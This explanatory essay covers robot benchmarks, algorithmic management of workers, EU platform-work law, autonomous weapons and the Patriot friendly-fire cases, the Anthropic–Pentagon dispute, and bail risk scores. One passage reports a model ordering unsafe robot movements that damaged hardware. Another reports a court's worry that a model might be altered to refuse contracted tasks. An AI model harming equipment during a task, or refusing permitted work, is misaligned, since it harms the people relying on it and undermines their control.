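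In laboratory tests, robots' performance depends heavily on the task. The robot in *Pickalo* (2026) picked a single known part out of a bin about 600 times an hour, with 97 percent success. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four learned systems on wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries. The best was about seven times slower than a person operating the same robot by remote control, and a person working by hand would presumably have been faster still. In *ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a robot succeeded in at least 95 of 100 attempts to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, but in only 8 of 20 attempts to line a bin with a bag.

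General-purpose AI models can now control robot arms too. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on six tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting the cap on a pen. The best models scored between 45 and 48 percent, with credit for partly finished tasks, but seldom completed a task. In 180 attempts at standing two bottles upright, the models got one bottle up six times and never both. The researchers allowed each model only 40 movements, and the models would probably have finished more tasks with a higher limit. The record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, though it can't double many more times because the maximum is 100 percent.

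*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat specialised robot software on most of twelve benchmarks. Astra first studied recorded demonstrations, then wrote its own programs to calculate how the arms should move. On real robots, it was good at picking things up from a table but had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. This fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills people find easy are often hard for machines. Leet and colleagues mention another team that stopped testing Astra on real arms after 33 trials because it kept ordering unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

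Companies' announcements are weaker evidence. BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* reports that Amazon presented a robot called Blue Jay in October 2025 and said it could already handle about 75 percent of the types of items the company stores. Amazon halted the project within six months and then said that Blue Jay had been a prototype. According to BGR, the robot was expensive and hard to manufacture. Cost is another reason people still do so much of the handling, because a robot that can do the job may cost more than a worker.

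Moravec's paradox still holds for handling soft, varied or tightly packed objects, but no longer for handling in general. Robots come close to human speed where engineers can limit which objects a robot handles and build a tool for the purpose. The remaining difficulty may not last, because general-purpose models are improving quickly. Realtid's *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* describes a Californian warehouse where people still deal with damaged or mislabelled goods, clear jams and load lorries. Amazon is already looking into automating the loading.

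### Sharing a line with a robot

The motor factory divided the work once and kept that division, but other researchers want people and robots to exchange tasks during a shift. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025), a review, includes methods that divide the work according to the person's fatigue, mental load and preferences. For example, a robot might take over the heavy parts towards the end of the day.

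A robot can't observe fatigue directly. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (Yusuf, Nasir and Khan, 2026) uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when some relevant facts are hidden. The model describes the situation by the tasks assigned, the distance between worker and robot, what each is doing, and the worker's levels of motivation and aggression. The robot assigns a probability to each possible situation, updates the probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected result over time.

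In a simplified example with invented numbers, the robot first estimates a 20 percent chance that the worker is tired. A tired worker spends more than a minute on a part 70 percent of the time, and a rested one only 20 percent of the time. When the worker takes more than a minute, the robot raises its estimate to 0.2 × 0.7 ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 47 percent.

Suppose that leaving the next part to a tired worker wastes 30 seconds, while taking it from a rested one wastes 10. The robot should take the part if the chance that she is tired is above 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25 percent. The slow part raised that chance above the threshold, so the robot should now step in instead of leaving the work to her. The full method also considers later steps, as ACAS X does when it compares alerting now with alerting in five seconds.

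Yusuf and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, where the programmers decide how a tired or angry worker behaves. In a real factory, the robot would have to infer a worker's mood from sensors such as cameras or a headset that records brain activity. Many workers would object to that, and the EU's AI Act bans employers from inferring emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. A button that lets the worker hand over a part would be less sophisticated, but her own sense of whether she is tired is more reliable than an estimate from camera images, and she would keep the authority to decide.

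### Equal treatment and injuries

Employers have a reasonable case for letting software manage people. Software applies the same target to everyone, whereas a human supervisor may give friends the easy aisles or overlook their lateness. Software can also redirect a thousand people within seconds when orders change, and its records can help a worker prove that she did her job.

In the Amazon letter, the company's lawyer used the argument from consistency against a former worker who claimed to have been fired for legally protected activity. The lawyer wrote that the worker had missed productivity targets, as had hundreds of others who lost their jobs. If that was right, the system had protected the company from a false accusation and the worker from a supervisor's grudge. But a target applied equally to everyone can still be unfair, because one that takes no account of pregnancy or a bad knee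 is much harder for some people to meet.

The injury figures are worrying, but they don't isolate the effect of the software. Infobae reports that a US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders concluded in 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded 30 percent more injuries than the industry average in 2023. According to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, a coalition of unions calculated that Amazon employed 39 percent of US warehouse workers in 2024 but had 56 percent of the serious injuries, which would make its serious injury rate about twice that of other warehouses. Amazon maintains that its robots improve safety.

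Both claims may be partly true. Business News This Week's *Long-Term Employment Outlook for Amazon Employees in the Robot Era* summarises a study of Amazon warehouses between 2016 and 2019. Severe injuries were 40 percent lower in warehouses with robots, but less severe injuries were 77 percent higher. The researchers suggested that a faster pace might explain the increase. When a robot brings the shelves, the worker no longer walks between them, so she lifts less but repeats the same reach far more often. If the pace is the cause, a lower target would prevent some of these injuries without removing the robots.

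There is less evidence about stress. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) cites a report by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, in which more than 40 percent of platform workers described intrusive surveillance, little autonomy and work that the app had turned into a game. These self-reports don't show how many of the workers would feel differently under a human boss.

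### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of software that manages workers, and a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers can also ask for a human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions. Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) notes that platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or collect data while she is off duty.

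The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls her. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that automated monitoring and decision-making count among the relevant facts, whatever the contract says, and that the platform must then prove she is self-employed.

The value of the human decision will depend on the conditions in which people make it. If software flags 300 accounts a day and one employee has eight hours to review them, she has 96 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the courier's explanation, let alone check it. She will probably approve nearly every flag, especially if disagreeing with the software hurts her own performance figures, and her decision would then be the kind of formality that Zheng and colleagues described. The rule also applies too late to help a rider who has already lost the best shifts because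 of a low score, although she may be able to ask for a review.

Most warehouse workers probably won't benefit from the EU's rules on platform work. According to Littler's *EU Platform Work Directive*, the rules cover a business only if, among other conditions, it provides a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, and organising individuals' paid work is an essential part of that service. Lawyers expect some companies that don't think of themselves as platforms to be covered. But a retailer that employs its own staff to pack its own goods doesn't obviously qualify, even if its software manages them as closely as a platform would.

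Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. According to Human Rights Watch, eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

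The European Commission can take governments that are late implementing a directive to court, which may fine them. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay over an earlier directive on whistle-blowers. The current delay matters to couriers because a directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. In most of the EU, a courier whose account is closed by an algorithm still has to rely on older laws.

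## Weapons that find their own targets

An attack involves three separate acts: deciding to use force, choosing the target, and guiding the weapon to it. People who argue about killer robots often treat these as a single decision. A commander decides to use force when he orders his troops to hold a bridge, and a gunner chooses the target when he picks one tank out of the approaching column. Guiding a missile onto that tank is a low-level task, and heat-seeking missiles have steered themselves since the 1950s.

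The common answer would leave the guidance to the machine and the other two acts to people. The US Department of Defense draws a similar line in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual target or a specific group of targets, even if the weapon then homes in by itself. It is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A specific group could be one formation of tanks, for example, but not every tank of a certain model. An operator who sends a weapon to attack any tank of that model it finds has left the choice of target to the machine.

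*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, even with these definitions. One reason is that the three acts can be hard to separate in practice.

### Drones that fly the last stretch alone

The small attack drones used in Ukraine come closest to a clear division of decisions between human and robot. The operator watches video from the drone's camera and steers the drone into the target by radio. The enemy jams the radio link, usually most heavily around the vehicles and trenches it most wants to protect, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Many attacks therefore fail in the last few hundred metres, after the operator has found the target.

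Engineers have responded by adding a small computer that can finish the flight. While the link still works, the operator marks the target on the video. The software stores the target's appearance, finds the target in each frame and steers to keep it in the centre. This needs no radio signal, so jamming the link no longer stops the attack.

In a hypothetical example, an operator keeps a usable picture to the end in 30 percent of attacks and hits the target in 80 percent of those, or 24 percent of all attacks. If he can mark the target from further away in 90 percent of attacks, and the software then hits it 70 percent of the time, the rate rises to 63 percent. The software steers less accurately than the operator, but jamming doesn't affect it. The size of the real gain is uncertain, because hit rates tend to come from companies that sell the software or armies that use it, and both have an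 interest in making it look effective.

Under the directive, such a drone is semi-autonomous, because a person has chosen to attack this particular lorry. But the machine can end up choosing the target without anyone intending it. If the lorry disappears behind a barn and a similar one comes out, the software may follow the wrong one. The operator might have noticed the mistake, but he can't call the drone off, because the jamming that made the software necessary also cuts him off from it.

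Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must end the attack or seek further input from the operator. A jammed drone can't reach its operator, so it has to end the attack when the match with the stored image becomes too poor. Someone has to set that threshold in advance. With a stricter threshold, drones will kill fewer people whom nobody chose to attack, but more drones will be wasted because they abandon attacks on lorries that were the right target. As with the alerts in ACAS X, the setting depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, but here the people at risk from a loose setting have no say in it.

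### The Patriot errors of 2003

The Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that this approach does not suit lower altitudes, where objects are harder to tell apart.

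Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, was coming at them. They sent the aircraft an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

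The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises eight contributory factors that the RAF's board of inquiry listed. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover the many types in use worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent met those criteria. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second kind of query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

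According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but even in a full minute the crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

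The crew had the authority not to fire, but the machine had already made the key decision by classifying the object as a missile. The rules allowed them to fire at a missile in self-defence, and if the classification had been correct, they could have died by waiting.

Commanders then wanted another check before each launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered his units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the units were in automatic mode, so his order caused a launch that no human had decided to make. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's own seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, and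 its pilot died.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, hitting eight and probably the ninth. It also identified three shortfalls. The electronic query system worked very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence units did not share enough information about what was in the sky. And the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than a war with 41,000 friendly flights and nine missile engagements.

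Operators could trust the system for good reasons and still be wrong, because mistakes were rare among friendly flights but common among launches. There were two mistaken launches in 41,000 friendly flights, or about one in 20,000. But US units made only 11 launches, so 18 percent of them were mistakes. If the Iraqis had fired 200 missiles at the same areas, the same two errors would have been about 1 percent of launches. The system could be equally reliable in both cases, but operators had much more reason to doubt each warning in the war the Army actually fought.

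The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, but this would also make crews more likely to reject real missiles. If more sceptical crews had refused to fire at half of the false tracks and one in ten of the real ones, then over the 11 launches they would have saved one friendly aircraft and let through about one ballistic missile, which might have killed far more people. After the second error, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to obtain permission. Luckily, the Iraqis fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas those units defended.

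Crews also need skills that they may have lost. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing that blamed 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which some of the skills for tracking aircraft had "atrophied". The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and changed the chain of command to add oversight. But in a 2006 test of new software, Hawley's team found that errors like those of 2003 were still all too frequent.

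### Following a robot that has already erred

The Patriot crews had learned to trust a system that was usually right. People may also follow a machine they have just seen fail. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment that Paul Robinette and his colleagues ran with 42 volunteers, most of them students. Each volunteer followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. Some saw it enter the wrong room and travel in a circle twice on the way. Several others saw it stop moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

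Once the volunteers were in the room with the door closed, the team filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteers opened the door and saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left the way they had come in, through a doorway with exit signs. According to Robinette, all of them followed the robot, however badly it had performed earlier. They began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

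The volunteers may have guessed that a university would not really put them in danger. They could also reasonably have thought that a robot with poor navigation still knew where the exits were. But in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so the time pressure probably made a difference. This is a reason to doubt that warning Patriot crews about the system's mistakes will be enough, since people can still follow a machine they know to be fallible when there is an alarm and little time to think.

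Approval can therefore become a formality even when the person keeps the right to refuse. The crew in the Patriot van had no independent information, and the people in the smoky corridor had some but did not use it. The drivers in Volvo's experiments had even better information, since they were looking straight at the obstacle, but they waited for the car to avoid it.

### How much human control to require

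Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, and it does not ban any type of weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon works against an enemy who adapts to it. Weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle by hand are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them and their targets are objects rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

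US officials have defended the word "appropriate" by arguing that the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation. A ship under attack from thirty missiles needs a fast response, while a commander planning a strike on a building has time to consider it. They also argue that closer manual control does not always serve the commander's intentions better, since a missile that steers itself may be less likely to hit a neighbouring house. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the phrase was ambiguous in the 2012 directive and that the new version did not clarify it. Hawley describes a similar problem with the Patriot, which had to operate under "positive human control". Nobody had clearly defined that phrase, and officials considered the requirement met even if it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

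Campaigners have instead demanded "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In most versions, the people in control must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. They must also have time to think, have a way to stop the attack, and be answerable for the result. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado could have stopped the attack but did not have enough information, so their control would fail this test.

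"Meaningful human control" is not much more precise than "appropriate", because people can disagree about how much information or time is enough. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to make it more exact. They proposed that a system is under meaningful human control if its behaviour responds to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, and if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. This test does not require anyone to press a button for each shot. The Patriot would still have failed it, because its criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile did not account for which weapons Iraq had, and the crew did not understand how often the system could be wrong.

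US practice may be moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisions moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare may require fully autonomous systems, but warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

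A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are working to set it up.

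### Whether machines could fight more lawfully

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier who sees a figure approaching may shoot first, because waiting could kill him. A robot can hold fire until the target is clear, since losing a robot matters much less. It also wouldn't attack out of revenge for a dead friend. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian or damaging property. Arkin proposed software that would block any attack that broke the rules. He supported a moratorium on such robots until they could match human soldiers.

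If Arkin is right, banning these robots would lead to more civilian deaths. His comparison is also the fair one, because people make terrible mistakes too. In the war in which Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

Whether robots could do better depends on which rule they have to follow. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians. Recognising a tank in a desert is close to a bounded task. It is much harder to tell whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his sheep, or whether a wounded soldier is trying to surrender. The enemy will also exploit any weakness in the software, and could, for example, paint its lorries to look like ambulances. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence for a weapon than for Auto GCAS, the aircraft ground-avoidance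 system, which has no enemy trying to fool it.

The laws also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This is a value judgement, so two officers who agree that a strike on a bridge will probably kill four civilians and delay the enemy by a day can disagree about whether to go ahead. Engineers could write an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage into an objective function, and a machine would apply it more consistently than tired officers. But the value of a day's delay depends on the rest of the campaign, which may change after the weapon is launched.

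Some opponents would object to these weapons however accurate they were. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power of life and death over people because machines have no morals and cannot die. On this view, whoever kills a person should at least be able to understand what the victim loses, and killing someone because data match a profile treats that person as an object. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that machines with the power to take lives without human involvement are morally repugnant.

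One objection is that killing people with ordinary weapons does not show them much respect either. An artillery crew may never see the people their shells kill, and it is hard to see why being killed by a soldier who hates you would be better. Defenders of the argument answer that the artillery crew could still refuse to fire if they learned that the target was a school. That is true, but it supports keeping a person who can refuse, which is closer to meaningful human control than to an absolute ban.

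The argument also applies better to some weapons than to others. Hardly anyone objects on grounds of dignity to shooting down a ballistic missile. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would therefore ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A Patriot in automatic mode could fall outside the ban on targeting people, since its targets are aircraft and missiles. But the Patriot system killed three people in 2003 after classifying their aircraft as missiles, so a rule about targets protects people only if the machine identifies those targets correctly.

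### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are usually responsible for what a machine does because they control it or can predict its behaviour. If a machine learns from experience and acts in ways its makers and users could not foresee, it may seem unfair to blame any of them. Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in 2007. If an autonomous weapon kills prisoners who have surrendered, the programmers can answer that they never told it to do so and warned that it might be unpredictable, and the commander can answer that he ordered an attack on soldiers. Nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting a just war requires that someone be responsible for each death.

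A common reply is that a commander who releases a weapon he knows is unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk, just as someone who fires into fog is responsible for whoever he hits. States are also responsible under international law for what their armed forces do, whatever weapon they use. These replies work well where the risk was obvious, but less well if the programmers, testers and commander were all careful and something unforeseeable still happened. One could call that an accident, which also happens with ordinary weapons, rather than a gap in responsibility. But armies would then have an incentive to build systems whose failures nobody could have foreseen.

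The Tornado case suggests that a gap can appear even when the machine does not learn. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and that no one faced charges or discipline. This was probably fair to the crew. But other people had each contributed only part of the cause: some chose the broad criteria, some sent the battery into action without its communications equipment, and some trained the crew to trust the screen.

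When an automated system fails, one person sometimes gets too much of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the nearest human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where many people blamed the operators for not realising that a valve was open. A light on their panel had misled them, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

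The F/A-18 case fits her description. An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and the board had judged the evidence with hindsight. He had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that using the automatic mode this way would lead to trouble, but the Army had not acted on the warning.

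Operators should still take the blame sometimes. Some are careless, and an operator who knew he could not be punished might pay less attention. Officers also accept responsibility for things they don't fully control when they take command. But Elish shows that putting a person in the loop can make a system look accountable without making it safer. Investigators can avoid this by asking what the operator could have known and done in the time available, and asking the same about the system's designers.

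### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government fought over who may set limits on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of American citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from certain military contracts. He used a law meant to protect military systems from foreign sabotage, and no American company had publicly received this label under it before.

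The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports both sides' arguments. Anthropic maintained that AI models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights. Its lawsuit, filed in March, accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety and giving it no chance to contest the designation. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers said that Anthropic's restrictions created uncertainty about how the military could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. They said the government made the designation because the company refused contract terms, not because of its opinions.

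Each side has won in court so far. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, she wrote that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". At the time, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran. In August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless". But the Pentagon had also made a second designation under a different law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the second one, two to one, on 25 September.

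The majority in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear the company would alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract. The military can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon, though the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

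Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic objects to autonomous weapons because its models aren't reliable enough, an objection that would no longer hold if they became so. The Pentagon objects to the company having the authority to decide, and can point out that voters choose the government but nobody elected Anthropic's managers to decide how the country defends itself. In Anthropic's favor, a supplier is normally free to decide what it will sell, and the engineers who build a model may know better than its users where it fails. The restrictions are also built into the software, so the company's choice takes effect in advance, as the settings of an objective function do, whether or not the commander agrees.

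### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva for five days to decide what to do next. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported legally binding rules within a relatively short time. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiating a treaty to prohibit or restrict these weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

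The members agreed on a compromise early on 21 November. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Guterres had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result weakened.

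Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a call for negotiations at a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Governments negotiated bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 outside the convention, after talks under it had failed to produce them. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the countries that accepted it.

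## Judges, bail and risk scores

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until his trial, which may be months away. She can release him on his promise to return, require him to deposit money first, or keep him in jail. Nobody has yet proved that he did anything wrong, and if he stays in jail he may lose his job or his home.

A large part of a bail decision is a prediction, although the common answer would leave the decision to the judge because it depends on the individual defendant and can take away his freedom. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) says that judges in New York City decide by predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. In many other places, judges also consider whether he would commit a new crime. The court finds out within months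 whether a released defendant did either, so this part of the decision is close to a bounded task. The rest is a value judgement about how likely a defendant must be to miss court before it is right to jail him.

### Simple rules against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as which students would get good grades and which prisoners would break parole. In nearly every study, the rule did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues did a similar review of 136 studies in 2000. The rule was clearly better in just under half of them, about equal to the experts in just under half, and clearly worse in eight.

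A rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while an expert may weigh them differently from one day to the next. She may also notice something that seems revealing but predicts nothing. But she can take account of facts the rule leaves out. Meehl imagined a rule that predicts, from a man's habits, that he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the rule. Meehl thought such cases were rare, however, and that experts should very seldom override a good rule.

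Many American courts now give judges a risk score based on a rule of this kind. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best known, adds up points for nine factors covering a defendant's age and criminal record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the evidence on such scores, cites validation studies of six tools used before trial. When comparing a defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend with one who didn't, the tools gave the first a higher score between 64 and 73 percent of the time, depending on the study. Chance would give 50 percent. This accuracy is only moderate, but it could still be better than a judge's.

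### The New York estimate

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known comparison in 2018, using the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it, and asked what would have happened if the model had made the bail decisions.

Nobody knows how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers could not assume that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, because the judge may have jailed them for something the records don't show, such as a gang tattoo. So the researchers used the fact that the court assigns cases to judges at random and that some judges are more lenient than others.

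Suppose two judges see the same mix of defendants. In this invented example, the lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and 18 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 80, and 15 of them miss court. The researchers let the program choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and they can check its choices because they know how all 90 behaved. If 6 of the 10 missed court, the program leaves 80 people free, of whom 12 missed court. It has released as many people as the strict judge with 20 percent fewer missed court dates, and the researchers didn't have to guess how any jailed defendant would have behaved.

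This method doesn't help with defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions about them. They estimated that the program could reduce crime, which in their main measure means failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

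As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They often released high-risk people whose current charge was minor, and treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges jailed additional people from all levels of risk, not just the next riskiest defendants. Even a program trained to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it learned their general habits without their inconsistency.

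These gains come from a simulation. Rambachan (2024) analyzed the same data more cautiously, with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 percent of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Results improved when the program decided only the kinds of cases in which judges made those mistakes. Whether the program should replace judges in every case depended on how one weighed jailing people against missed court dates.

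Still, if the estimates are even half right, the common answer of leaving the prediction to judges keeps many people in jail without making the public safer.

### The Wisconsin trial

A score that predicts well may still not help if the judge ignores it or follows it in the wrong cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a randomised trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of them, the judge saw the PSA's scores and a recommendation either to release the defendant on his signature or to require cash bail. The researchers calculated the recommendation for the other cases too, but did not show it to the judge.

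| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| PSA recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge's decision matched the PSA | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, but required bail about as often as before. (Some defendants pay and go home, so cash bail does not always mean jail.)

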